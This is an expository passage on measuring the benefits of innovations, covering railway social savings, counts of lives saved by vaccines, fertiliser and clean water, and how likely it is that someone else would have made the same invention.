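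The formula also overstates the gain when people buy more of a service because it has become cheap. It values every extra ton at the full fall in price, although shippers would not have sent those tons at the old price. The size of this response is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases change when the price changes by 1 per cent. Leunig shows that with an elasticity of −1, where halving the price doubles purchases, the true gain to consumers is 69 per cent of the social saving if an invention halves the price, but only 26 per cent if it cuts the price to a tenth. Social savings are therefore least reliable for the inventions that changed prices most. Fogel later put the correction for his farm goods at 28 per cent.

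### Market access and the price of land

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, measured the loss through the price of farmland instead of the cost of freight. Comparing counties with and without railways would not reveal the national loss, because by 1890 railways ran almost everywhere, and a new line could help one county by taking customers from another.

They summarised each county's position in the whole transport network with a measure called market access:

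$$MA_o = \sum_{d \neq o} \tau_{od}^{-\theta} L_d$$

The sum for county *o* covers every other county *d*. L is the population of *d*, and τ is the cost of delivering goods there, written as a multiple of their price. The parameter θ sets how quickly trade falls as delivery costs rise. A county has good market access if it can cheaply reach places where many people live.

A computer found the cheapest route between every pair of counties, using rates of 0.63 cents per ton-mile by rail, 0.49 by water and 23.1 by wagon, plus 50 cents a ton for each loading or unloading. If two counties are 500 miles apart and each has a station, sending a ton between them by rail costs $4.15. Without the railway, the ton might have to travel 40 miles by wagon and 700 by river, which would cost $13.67. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg 2024) later estimated an average price of $38.70 a ton and a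 θ of about 3. With those values, a thousand customers at the far end would count as about 730 with the railway and 400 without it.

Donaldson and Hornbeck then estimated how much the value of a county's farmland rose as its market access improved, and recalculated access for 1890 with every railway removed. Without railways, farmland would have lost 60.2 per cent of its value. Because land prices reflect future income, multiplying this loss by the interest rate gives the annual loss, which was 3.22 per cent of GNP, or about $390 million.

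Land prices can measure the whole loss because land is the only thing in the model that cannot move, so landowners bear all of it. Investors move their capital elsewhere, and workers emigrate until those who remain are as well off as before. This reduces the American population by 58 per cent.

The answer is close to Fogel's 2.7 per cent, although the method is very different. The agreement is not strong confirmation, because both calculations assume that markets were efficient, meaning that the last worker or ton of iron added exactly as much value as it cost. If a factory closes in such an economy, the resources it frees are worth as much as its output, so the country loses only the extra cost of transport or the fall in land values.

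### When expansion is worth more than it costs

Hornbeck and Rotemberg examined the assumption that markets were efficient using the American census of manufactures, which recorded the revenue of factories in each county and their spending on materials, labour and capital. If markets had been efficient, factories would have spent nearly all their revenue on these inputs. On average they spent about 80 per cent. Hornbeck and Rotemberg interpret the gap as a sign that factories used too few inputs, because some firms had the power to charge high prices and others could not borrow enough to grow.

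If a mill that makes $100 of cloth from $80 of inputs doubled in size on the same terms, the country would gain $20 more than the extra inputs cost. Chicago Booth Review's *Where Does New Technology Have the Biggest Impact?* (2023) gives the example of a county with one dominant textile company, which makes too little cloth and keeps its margins high. A railway that leads the company to produce more is worth more to the country than the freight charges it saves.

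The census data fit this account. Counties whose market access grew by one standard deviation more than that of their neighbours between 1860 and 1880 had 19 per cent more manufacturing revenue. Their spending on inputs rose by similar percentages, and the surplus of revenue over costs rose by 20 per cent. These counties had more factories, but the factories did not become noticeably better at turning inputs into output, and the gap between value and cost did not shrink.

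Hornbeck and Rotemberg call the total surplus "aggregate productivity". Unlike TFP as growth accountants usually interpret it, this measure can rise without any improvement in technique. Some of the growth in one county came at the expense of others, so they needed a model of the whole country to estimate the national effect. In the model, removing the railways while holding the 1890 population constant lowers aggregate productivity by 5.5 per cent. This figure leaves out the extra cost of transport itself, so they add Fogel's 2.7 per cent, for a total about three times his estimate.

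### How many people would have come

Holding the population constant is a strong assumption for a country that took in millions of immigrants in the nineteenth century. Hornbeck and Rotemberg therefore made a second calculation, in which people leave, or never arrive, until workers are as well off as they actually were. The 1890 population is then 66 per cent lower, between its actual levels in 1840 and 1870, and aggregate productivity is 26.7 per cent lower.

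| Fall in US population without railways (%) | Fall in workers' welfare (%) | Loss of aggregate productivity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7 | 5.5 |
| 33 | 22 | 14 |
| 51 | 13 | 20 |
| 66 | 0 | 26.7 |

The 33 per cent case leaves out everyone born abroad and the white American-born children of foreign-born parents. Hornbeck and Rotemberg think the truth probably lies between the two extremes.

The 26.7 per cent is not the fall in the size of the economy, which would be much larger with two thirds of the people gone. It is the part of the lost output that exceeds the cost of the inputs no longer in use. Most of it comes from a short multiplication. Across the economy, output was worth more than its inputs cost by about 13 cents for each dollar of sales. Inputs fall by about two thirds, which is 1.11 on a logarithmic scale, and total sales are 1.6 times GDP because firms sell to one another:

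$$0.132 \times 1.11 \times 1.6 \approx 0.23$$

That is a loss of about 21 per cent. The other 6 points or so come from activity also shifting towards counties where the gap between value and cost was smaller.

Migration lowers aggregate productivity only if inputs were underused. Otherwise, productivity would not change, however many people left. Donaldson and Hornbeck assume an efficient economy, and their estimated loss is only 3.22 per cent of GNP even though more than half the population leaves. The 27 per cent estimate depends on assuming both that people leave and that inputs were underused.

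The table also shows that the national loss is a poor guide to how workers would have fared. The national loss is smallest when nobody can leave, but workers are then worse off by a third because they crowd into the counties near water and pay more for goods. When they can leave freely, the national loss is almost five times larger, but no worker is worse off, since the model assumes they would have lived equally well elsewhere. Someone ranking innovations by their effect on human welfare might reasonably care more about the first case.

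The reliability of the 27 per cent estimate depends mostly on the size of the gap. Hornbeck and Rotemberg had detailed cost figures only for manufacturing, and they assumed that farms and other businesses had the same underused inputs. If only factories had them, the estimated loss falls to 16.5 per cent. Any cost that the census missed would also be counted as part of the gap. Their 99 per cent confidence interval of 24.7 to 26.9 per cent allows only for chance variation in the data, which matters far less than the assumption about farms.

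### Would more canals have helped?

The 27 per cent already allows for the rivers and canals that existed. Fogel argued that without railways Americans would also have dug more canals, and he planned 37 of them, totalling 5,000 miles, using maps to check the gradients. With these canals, better roads and the abandonment of remote land, his estimate of the saving from railways on short hauls of farm goods could fall as low as 0.8 per cent of GNP.

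Hornbeck and Rotemberg added the same canals to their model and found that they would have helped little. The loss is 26.7 per cent without the canals and 23.5 per cent with them, so the canals replace only 12 per cent of what the railways provided. Donaldson and Hornbeck had also found that canals and better country roads would do little to protect the value of farmland. Even with these additions, waterways could not reach most of the places that railways reached, and goods had to travel to the nearest waterway by wagon.

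Expensive railways would have been a much better substitute than cheap canals. If railways had charged double their actual rates, the loss would have been only 8.7 per cent. Similarly, if construction had stopped in 1880 the loss in 1890 would have been 2.6 per cent, against 22.3 per cent if it had stopped in 1850. (Supposing that railways had come later, instead of never, is a different counterfactual.)

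All estimates of this kind are uncertain because the older technology might have improved further if it had not been replaced. Engineers had largely stopped improving canals by 1890 because railways had taken their traffic, so nobody knows how cheap water transport would have become if it had stayed the main way to move freight.

### Is the social saving an upper bound?

Paul David argued in 1969 that Fogel's upper bound was too low. Some industries have lower unit costs when they are larger. Cheap transport lets them sell to more customers and grow, but a calculation of freight charges doesn't include the resulting fall in their costs. David suggested that the full benefits could be ten times the social saving. Leunig calls this a very strong claim, weakened by David's failure to name any such industry, but accepts the principle and offers Sears as an example. By 1897 the mail-order company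 had a 786-page catalogue with perhaps 40,000 products, and it could hardly have run that business on canals.

The 2024 estimate, also about ten times Fogel's, supports David's conclusion more than his explanation. Hornbeck and Rotemberg assume that doubling a factory's inputs doubles its output, so economies of scale play no part in their main result. They also found that the average factory barely grew where market access improved, which counts against David's account, at least for individual factories. But their efficiency measure uses revenue, so it could miss lower costs that factories passed on as lower prices.

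Both objections undermine the upper bound in the same way. Fogel reasoned that adjusting to the loss of railways would make the loss smaller. That is true if the activities that disappeared were worth only what they cost, but if they were worth more, losing them adds to the loss. So if people sent extra freight because rail was cheap, Fogel's figure is too high in an efficient economy but may be far too low in an inefficient one. Hornbeck (2025), in *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments*, concludes that social savings "are not a meaningful upper bound".

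Fogel's estimate seems too low for American railways, even on the cautious figures. The 5.5 per cent loss with a constant population leaves out the cost of transport, yet it already exceeds his 4.7 per cent for all freight. A narrower version of his claim still holds, since boats could have carried the Midwest's grain and meat to the East at modest extra cost.

The problem probably extends beyond the nineteenth century. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that the gap between value and cost in American manufacturing was about 0.3 in 1997, larger than in their historical data. A social saving calculated for a recent technology could therefore miss large gains if the technology led underused industries to expand.

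Differences in method also make social savings hard to compare across innovations. Crafts estimated the social savings from Britain's stationary steam engines at 1.84 per cent of GDP in 1910, so American railways rank somewhat higher on Fogel's estimate of 2.7 per cent. The 2024 estimate for railways is more than fourteen times Crafts's figure, but his figure leaves out any gain from expanding underused industries, so most of that gap would come from the change of method.

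## Counting lives saved

Social savings work better for measuring railways than vaccines, because a child who would have died of measles had no costlier substitute to buy. For innovations that mainly keep people alive, researchers and journalists usually count lives saved instead.

### How the count works

The basic calculation multiplies the number of people an innovation reached by the fall in their risk of dying, and adds up the results over the years:

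$$\text{Lives saved} = \sum_t N_t\,(r_t^{\text{without}} - r_t^{\text{with}})$$

N is the number of people reached in year *t*, and the two r terms are their risks of dying without and with the innovation. Suppose a vaccine reaches 10 million children a year for fifty years and cuts their chance of dying of a disease from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. It saves 190,000 children a year, or 9.5 million in all.

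Health workers can count doses, and statisticians can estimate how many vaccinated children still die of the disease. But nobody can observe the risk of dying of it without the vaccine. This example assumes that risk stays at 2 per cent for all fifty years. If better food and hospitals would have steadily lowered it to 0.5 per cent by the end, the vaccine saved only about 5.8 million children. The calculation also assumes that nobody else would ever have developed the vaccine, which is called a removal counterfactual.

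### Two lists of lifesaving innovations

The Science Heroes list, updated in 2025, ranks fertiliser, blood transfusion (1.1 billion lives saved) and high-yield wheat above penicillin (203 million), insulin (200 million) and water chlorination (177 million). It gives no method for any of these figures.

Some of these estimates are hard to believe. If Karl Landsteiner's discovery of blood groups in 1901 had saved 1.1 billion lives, that would be about 9 million a year since then. Roughly 50 million people a year died of all causes over that period, so transfusion would have had to prevent one death for every five or six that happened, although much of the world had no blood banks for decades.

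The World Economic Forum's 2018 article *These discoveries saved billions of lives* reproduced a different list, by the health-care company AperionCare. Five of the list's fifty entries are credited with saving exactly a billion lives each, which suggests that the figures are rough guesses and makes it impossible to rank the five.

| Innovation | Science Heroes (million lives) | World Economic Forum (million lives) |
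|---|---|---|
| Synthetic fertiliser | 2,300 | 1,000 |
| Blood transfusion | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Green Revolution | 245 (wheat only) | 1,000 |
| Vaccines | about 400, in separate entries | 1,000 |
| Antibiotics | 203 (penicillin only) | hundreds |
| Water chlorination | 177 | hundreds |
| Toilets | not listed | 1,000 |

Part of the disagreement comes from how much each entry covers. The Green Revolution included new rice as well as new wheat, so a larger figure for the whole than for wheat alone is reasonable, but neither list gives evidence that it should be four times larger. Science Heroes splits vaccines by disease, which lowers each one's rank. AperionCare puts vaccines in one entry but also lists the bifurcated needle, a forked needle for smallpox vaccination, separately and credits it with saving hundreds of millions of lives, so adding up its entries counts some people twice.

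Our World in Data's *Counting lives saved is difficult* charts many of the Science Heroes figures but takes all such estimates "with a grain of salt", partly because none of the scientists worked alone.

Much better estimates are possible. Shattock and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health*, estimated the effect of vaccination against 14 diseases over the fifty years from 1974, when the World Health Organization launched its global immunisation programme. They worked out how many people of each age had received each vaccine, then used models of each disease to compare the deaths that occurred with the deaths there would have been without vaccination in those years. They estimated that vaccination saved 154 million lives, including 146 million children under five. Measles vaccine accounted for about 94 million, which is not far from the 130 million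 on the Science Heroes list, given that doctors began using the vaccine in 1963, before the period studied.

A billion lives for all vaccines looks much too high beside this. The 14 diseases do not include smallpox, but adding Science Heroes' 122 million for its eradication brings the total to only about 276 million. Vaccination before 1974 would have to account for the rest. Shattock and colleagues also had to assume that nothing else would change in a world without vaccines. Governments facing constant measles epidemics might have spent more on treating the sick, which would make the true figure somewhat lower.

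### Where the fertiliser figure comes from

The Science Heroes list credits fertiliser with saving 2.3 billion lives, far more than any other entry, so the source of that figure matters. The closest match in the research literature is a later, lower estimate by Smil that about 40 per cent of the world depended on synthetic nitrogen, or 2.4 billion of six billion people. Other estimates are higher. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al.) puts the share at 48 per cent in 2008, or about 3.2 billion people. Our World in Data puts it at about half of today's population, or around 4 billion.

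Each of these figures counts the people alive on one date whom farmers could not have fed without synthetic nitrogen, so the figures rise as the world's population grows. Erisman and his colleagues also made a cumulative count, in which fertiliser supported about 4 billion births between 1908 and 2008, or 42 per cent of all births in that time. Penicillin's 203 million is presumably a cumulative count too, but of deaths avoided.

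That difference matters more than the choice between 40 and 48 per cent. Suppose a country's farms can feed 10 million people, until fertiliser lets them feed 20 million and the population doubles. Without fertiliser, parents might have had just as many children, and the extra ones would have starved. Or people might have married later and had smaller families, so the population would have stayed at 10 million and nobody would have starved. Fertiliser feeds an extra 10 million people in both cases, but it prevents millions of deaths in the first and none in the second.

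Without synthetic ammonia, some of the people it now feeds would probably have died early and others would never have been born. Our World in Data acknowledges both possibilities, saying that the billions who depend on the Haber-Bosch process would otherwise have died prematurely "or never been born at all". Some philosophers think that making a new life possible is as valuable as saving an existing one, and others think it has no value of that kind. Anyone who ranks fertiliser above penicillin because 2.3 billion is more than 203 million is treating the two as equally valuable, probably without meaning to.

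Lists of lifesaving innovations also leave out deaths that the innovations caused. Erisman and his colleagues link explosives made from synthetic ammonia to between 100 and 150 million deaths in twentieth-century wars. Subtracting all of these deaths would overstate the harm, because armies would have killed some of these people with other explosives. A net figure would therefore have to estimate what would have happened without the innovation, both for the deaths and for the lives saved.

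### Clean water in American cities

Fertiliser's effect is hard to estimate because nearly the whole world adopted it. The effect of clean water should be easier to estimate, because American cities cleaned their water in different years and the government recorded deaths in each city. Economists' estimates have still differed widely.

Between 1900 and 1940 the American death rate fell by 40 per cent, mostly because fewer people died of infections, and life expectancy rose from 47 to 63. During this period cities were adopting two new technologies for cleaning water. Filtration passes water through sand, which strains out dirt and removes most bacteria. Chlorination kills bacteria with a chemical and is far cheaper. In 1908 Jersey City became the first American city to chlorinate its whole water supply.

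In *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances*, Cutler and Miller (2004) studied 13 large cities from 1900 to 1936. City councils often argued for years about whether to clean the water, who should do it and which filter to buy, so the year a plant opened was largely a matter of chance. Cutler and Miller could therefore compare changes in death rates between cities that had just adopted a technology and cities that had not. They concluded that clean water caused nearly half of the fall in total mortality and three quarters of the fall in infant mortality. Filtration alone cut total mortality by 15 per cent and infant mortality by 35 per cent.

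These effects are surprisingly large. Cutler and Miller estimate that the decline of waterborne diseases accounted for only about 8 per cent of the fall in total mortality, so most of the benefit had to come from fewer deaths from other diseases. That may have happened to some extent. After Chicago began drawing its water from further out in Lake Michigan, deaths from pneumonia and tuberculosis fell along with deaths from typhoid.

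Anderson, Charles and Rees (2019), in *Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, repeated Cutler and Miller's analysis with 25 cities and data to 1940. They also tested sewage treatment, new aqueducts and rules for clean milk. They agreed with Cutler and Miller that filtration cut typhoid deaths by more than a third. But they found that it reduced infant mortality by only 11 to 12 per cent and total mortality by 1 or 2 per cent, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. Infant deaths in these cities fell from 383 per 100,000 residents in 1900 to 80 in 1940. They estimate that the 1940 figure would have been 97 without any filtration plants.

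One study found no sign that chlorination saved lives. In some versions of the analysis, infant mortality was 9 to 10 per cent higher after a city chlorinated its water, but the result disappeared with small changes in method, so it is probably a fluke.

To find out why their results were so different, Anderson and colleagues obtained Cutler and Miller's data and corrected them one step at a time. The table gives the estimated effect of filtration in log points. A log point is almost the same as 1 per cent for small changes, but a fall of 43 log points is a fall of 35 per cent.

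| Step | Infant mortality | Total mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | −43 | −16 |
| Remove false zeros for Memphis | −37 | −13 |
| Correct the infant death counts | −13 | – |
| Use one method for city populations | – | −8 |
| Correct the dates of filtration and chlorination | −4 | −4 |
| Switch statistical method, same cities and years | −10 | −4 |

The biggest single change came from correcting the infant death counts, since 79 of the 410 were wrong. A few were copying errors. For Pittsburgh in 1901, Cutler and Miller had entered 6,578 deaths, the number for all ages, instead of 1,580 infant deaths. Most of the errors were systematic and affected nine cities between 1910 and 1917. For those years Cutler and Miller had separate counts for white and non-white infants, and they weighted each count by that group's share of the population instead of weighting the death rates. If 100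 infants died in each group in a city that was 60 per cent white, this method would give 100 deaths instead of 200. In Memphis and New Orleans the recorded figures were about half the true ones.

Cutler and Miller (2020), in *Comment on "Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts"*, accepted these corrections and agreed that the effect on infants was much smaller than they had thought. After correcting what they considered clear mistakes, they still found that filtration explained 38 per cent of the fall in total mortality, compared with 43 per cent originally. They regarded the remaining differences as matters of judgement.

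The studies differed on when a city counts as having clean water. Cutler and Miller telephoned the waterworks for dates, while Anderson and colleagues relied on historical articles. Philadelphia opened its filters in stages between 1902 and 1909, so several dates are defensible. How they counted a plant's first year mattered even more. Anderson and colleagues counted a plant that opened in September as operating for a third of that year. When Cutler and Miller counted it as a full year, the estimated effect on infant mortality rose from 5 log points to 15. Thirteen cities are probably too few to settle the size of the effect if such a small choice can triple the estimate.

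Cutler and Miller also tried all 8,192 combinations of the two sets of dates, and every estimate for total mortality fell within the confidence interval of their own estimate. This gives their estimate only limited support because the interval was wide, from roughly 2 to 21 per cent.

The other disagreement was about how many people lived in each city. Calculating a death rate requires a population figure, and the census counted people only once every ten years. For 1910 to 1917, Cutler and Miller used the Census Bureau's published death rates, for which officials had assumed that each city was still growing as it had between 1900 and 1910. Anderson and colleagues instead estimated population by drawing a straight line between the 1910 and 1920 censuses. Their rejoinder, *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality* (Anderson, Charles and Rees 2019), points out that the Bureau's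 method gives Detroit just over 600,000 people in 1917, while the straight line gives more than 800,000. Detroit's death rate for that year is therefore 1,894 per 100,000 by the Bureau's method and 1,405 by the straight line.

Anderson and colleagues make the stronger case. A straight line misses wars and epidemics, but the old projections were badly wrong for some cities, and Cutler and Miller switched to the other method after 1917. A later study of the same 13 cities by Cutler and two other economists also put filtration's effect on total mortality at only about 4 per cent. The 38 per cent share is therefore probably much too high, though filtration's effects on typhoid and, more modestly, on infant deaths look real.

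Chlorinating water can still save lives. A later study of American cities by Anderson and his colleagues, summarised in NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, found that chlorination cut deaths among Black infants by 9 per cent but had no observable effect on white infants. This may be because poorer families were less able to boil their water or had less well-nourished children. *Water Treatment and Child Mortality* (Więcek, 2023) describes a pooled analysis of 15 modern randomised trials with about 25,000 children, in which treatment lowered the odds of a child's death by 30 per cent (interval 7 to 51 per cent).

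The fall in risk used to count the lives saved by chlorine therefore depends on how dirty the water was, what else people could do about it and how healthy they were to begin with. A worldwide figure such as 177 million requires applying a fall in risk measured in some places to others, and the Science Heroes list does not show where it was measured.

Sewers may have mattered more than water treatment plants. Every major American city already had sewers by the early 1900s, so Anderson and colleagues could not test their effect. They cite a study of Massachusetts in which clean water and sewers together accounted for nearly half of the fall in infant mortality between 1880 and 1920. This gives some support for ranking toilets highly, but not for the claim that they saved a billion lives.

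### Life-years and money

Saving a life means delaying a death, and the length of the delay varies greatly. Shattock and colleagues estimate that each death prevented by vaccination gave an average of 66 more years of full health, because nearly all the people saved were small children. A drug for heart disease may give an elderly patient ten more. Many health economists therefore count life-years, or healthy life-years, instead of lives.

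To compare these gains with economic ones, economists convert them into money using the value of a statistical life. They infer it from what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death, or accept to take one on. If workers demand an extra $900 a year to do a job with an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 such workers receive an extra $9 million a year and, on average, one additional worker dies, so the value of a statistical life is $9 million. This figure describes how people treat small risks and is not the price of any particular person.

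In *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006), the economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel spread this value over a person's remaining years to put a price on each extra year of life. They estimated that longer lives added about $3.2 trillion a year to American wealth between 1970 and 2000, about half of average annual GDP. National accounts leave this gain out, so growth accounting cannot credit it to any technology.

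Converting lives saved into money gives a reliable figure only if the count of lives is reliable. Cutler and Miller calculated in 2004 that clean water cost about $500 per life-year saved and returned $23 for every dollar spent. If filtration cut total mortality by 2 per cent instead of 15, a rough rescaling lowers the return to about $3 and raises the cost per life-year to about $3,700. Clean water would still be a good investment, and it is cheaper in poor countries now. In their working paper on the modern trials, Kremer, Luby and colleagues (2023) put the cost at $28 to $72 per healthy life-year.

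The choice of unit can also reverse a ranking. Science Heroes credits statins, which lower cholesterol, with saving 26 million lives and vitamin A for children with saving 23 million. Suppose each person saved by statins gains ten years and each child saved by vitamin A gains sixty. Vitamin A then leads in years of life gained, by 1.38 billion to 260 million. Suppose also that the statin patients live in rich countries, where people would pay $150,000 for another year of life, and the children live in poor countries, where people could pay only $5,000. Statins then lead in dollar value, by $39 trillion to $6.9 trillion.

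| | Statins | Vitamin A |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 26 million | 23 million |
| Life-years gained | 260 million | 1,380 million |
| Value at what people could pay | $39 trillion | $6.9 trillion |

Statins rank first by lives saved, vitamin A by life-years saved, and statins again by monetary value. Statins lead on monetary value only because willingness to pay depends on income, so a year of a poor child's life counts for a thirtieth as much as a year of a rich patient's. If every life-year were valued at $150,000, vitamin A would lead by about five to one.

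## Counterfactual timing: how much later an innovation would have come

Statins and vitamin A can rank differently depending on whether we measure lives, life-years or dollars, but the underlying counts all use a removal counterfactual, in which the innovation never arrives. For most inventions, a delay is more plausible, because someone else would probably have succeeded eventually. In that case, people would have lost only the benefits they missed during the delay.

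### What a delay costs

Suppose people began using an innovation T years ago, and let b(s) be the yearly benefit it brings s years after its first use. The total benefit up to today is:

$$B(T) = \int_0^T b(s)\,ds$$

Now suppose that the innovation had arrived d years later and then spread exactly as it really did. By today people would have used it for only T − d years, so the loss is:

$$B(T) - B(T-d) = \int_{T-d}^{T} b(s)\,ds$$

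A delay of d years therefore costs, up to today, as much as the innovation has brought in its last d years.

Suppose doctors introduced a vaccine a hundred years ago. The number of lives it saves each year rises steadily from zero to 2 million over the first fifty years and then stays there, for a total of 150 million. If the vaccine had come ten years later, it would have had ten fewer years at 2 million and saved 20 million fewer lives. A removal counterfactual credits it with all 150 million, which is 7.5 times as many.

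The formula gives the size of the loss but not when it occurs. All 20 million extra deaths would have come in the first sixty years, when the late vaccine would have saved fewer people than the real one. For the last forty years, the two would have saved equally many.

When an innovation's benefits are still growing, the share lost to a delay depends on the growth rate. If benefits have always grown at a rate g, a delay of d years removes a share 1 − e^(−gd) of the total. A ten-year delay therefore removes 18 per cent of the total when benefits grow at 2 per cent a year, and 39 per cent when they grow at 5 per cent.

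All this assumes that a delay in invention shifts the whole adoption curve, and it might not. Farmers used little synthetic nitrogen before 1950. If they were mainly waiting for better seed or more money, an ammonia factory that opened in 1923 instead of 1913 might have left the harvests of the 1960s unchanged, and the loss would be small. If they were waiting for the industry to learn to make fertiliser cheaply, the same delay would shift the whole curve, and the loss would equal the last ten years of food for around 4 billion people.

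The formula also gives almost no loss for a technology that people have stopped using, because it assumes the late version would have been used for just as long. If the successor had still arrived on schedule, the loss would be the benefits of the technology's last d years of use.

The formula can understate the loss from a delay if other innovations depend on the late one. In the extreme case, all other innovations are delayed too, and the whole economy runs d years behind. With growth of 2 per cent a year, a two-year delay would then leave people about 4 per cent poorer in every later year.

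### How often inventors had rivals

The formula requires an estimate of d, and the usual evidence is that several people often invent the same thing. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell filed his patent for the telephone a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, the theory of natural selection and the telephone.

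Another sociologist, Robert Merton, had found 261 examples by 1961 and drew a bolder conclusion. A blog post on his work, *Classics in Historiography of Science*, quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, a discovery has only one discoverer because rivals heard the news and stopped working on it. Merton's evidence included the work of Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished, so other scientists had to make them again after his death. Merton also pointed to scientists' anxiety about being first, which, as the historian John Hedley Brooke explains, suggests that they expect someone else to make the same discovery.

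The hypothesis is hard to test, because a discovery made by one person can always be explained as a race that ended early. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, also limited it by arguing that if funders paid for only one team in order to avoid duplication, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable" for some time. The delay therefore depends on how many people are working on the problem, and a scientific genius does the work of many others. This makes d hard to estimate, because historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many people were trying.

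Lists of examples cannot show how common multiple invention is. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, tried to find out in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* by starting from a list that somebody else had drawn up for a different purpose. He took Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, kept the roughly 190 that date from 1800 to 1970, and looked for other inventors of each. He sorted what he found into three grades:

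- Someone else described the idea, with a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld patented something like the transistor in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Labs applied for its own patent, but he probably never built one.
- Someone else made a serious attempt. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia with high pressure and a metal catalyst before Haber succeeded.
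- Someone else succeeded or nearly did, as Joseph Swan did with the light bulb and Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain both did with the jet engine.

Potter found a rival of any grade for 105 of the inventions (55 per cent), and one that succeeded or nearly succeeded for 72 (38 per cent). The share hardly varied between electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions, and he saw no clear change over time. He tried to leave out copies, but he generally trusted historians who said two efforts were independent.

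Rival teams are much rarer in ordinary research. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several attempts to measure how often researchers across whole fields work on the same result. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics, and 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were currently working on. If they were on average halfway through, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit each result in a shared database before publication, so Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could see when two teams had been working on the same protein. They found this for 2.9 per cent of proteins.

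Estimates from patents are much lower. Until 2013 the American patent office held a special proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 such cases between 1998 and 2014, equal to 0.02 per cent of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications. Clancy instead used later applications that the office rejected as not new, and estimated that inventors might reinvent up to 8 per cent of patented inventions within a decade. He puts little weight on this figure, since some of those applicants may have copied the earlier invention and other inventors may have searched the records and given up.

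Clancy used the rates for papers to make a rough estimate of delay. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody does in twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, which he thinks plausible for important ideas, it is 12 per cent.

The average wait is one divided by the yearly chance, so it is forty years at 2.5 per cent and ten years at 10 per cent. For the imaginary vaccine, a forty-year delay would lead to 80 million deaths and a ten-year delay to 20 million. The estimate of d therefore matters at least as much as the count of lives.

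There is good evidence that important problems attract more rivals. In structural biology, the protein that attracted the most interest had almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical one. Papers on proteins that two teams had solved received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for papers on other proteins. The extra competition probably explains much of the gap between Clancy's rates and Potter's, because Potter studied only inventions that changed history. The two also measured different things, since Hagstrom's academics reported being beaten during a single project, while Potter set no limit on how many years could separate one inventor from the next.

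### From several inventors to a short delay

That missing time limit is a serious problem for inferring d. Ogburn and Thomas's list includes nearly simultaneous discoveries, such as two astronomers' calculations of Neptune's position in 1845, but it also pairs Immanuel Kant's 1755 theory of how the solar system formed with Pierre-Simon Laplace's from 1796, and Archimedes with a Dutch engineer who wrote in 1608. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) cites an argument that Pappus, around AD 300, and Paul Guldin, in the early seventeenth century, independently found the same theorems about volumes and surfaces. If that is right, the theorems had more than one discoverer, but the delay was still about 1,300 years.

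Describing an idea is also much easier than making it work. Of Potter's 105 cases, 33 rest only on a description or a failed attempt. Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built a working transistor with the materials of 1926. Gwern argues in *Timing Technology* that people often foresee a technology long before it is feasible, and that those who try too early fail for reasons that have little to do with the idea. In 1935 the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan estimated that an average of 176 years passed between the first thought of an invention and the first working machine or patent.

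An early description is still evidence about d, because it suggests that something other than the idea held the invention up. Once the missing material or component arrives, several people are likely to be ready to use it, so losing any one of them would probably cause only a short delay, though losing whoever supplied the missing component might cause a long one.

Delay in use can also be longer than delay in invention. Merton stressed that scientists often publish findings that nobody notices, and that others must rediscover before they have any effect. He thought a second or third discoverer was useful because repeated announcements are harder to miss.

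The transatlantic telegraph cable shows the same thing in engineering. The first cable, in 1858, worked for about a month, so engineers knew it could be done. The next working cable came eight years later, mostly because nobody would pay for it. Grace (2020), of AI Impacts, notes that one businessman, Cyrus Field, seems to have led all five attempts, put in substantial money of his own, and kept raising funds and forming new companies after early failures had discouraged others. She suspects that Field, who would not appear on a list of inventors, may have brought fast communication across the ocean forward by years.

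### Discoveries far ahead of their time

It is harder to show that nobody else was close to a discovery. Rivals usually drop a problem when they hear that someone has solved it, so the absence of a second discoverer is weak evidence. Cases where the news did not reach rivals are more informative.

Greek philosophers had concluded by the fourth century BC that the Earth is a sphere, and Aristotle set out evidence for it. Chinese scholars had a long astronomical tradition, but still described the Earth as square when Jesuit missionaries tried to persuade them otherwise in the sixteenth century. Some writers think that people worked out the Earth's shape only once, and that everyone else learned it from the Greeks. If so, two thousand years without a second discovery is strong evidence that others would not soon have made it if the Greeks had not.

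Gregor Mendel's work on inheritance in peas gives a nearly direct measurement of d. He presented it in 1865, and three botanists arrived at similar results in 1900, which put him 35 years ahead of his field. But hardly anyone used his results in the meantime, so genetics would have progressed almost the same without him. A discovery can have a small counterfactual effect because it is far ahead of its time.

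Vulcanised rubber is a plausible example of an invention that would otherwise have come much later. Charles Goodyear found out how to make rubber durable. Thomas Hancock also developed a process in England, but Potter reports that he apparently began only after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked backwards from it. The evidence is weaker than for Mendel, because once the samples were in circulation nobody had a reason to start from scratch.

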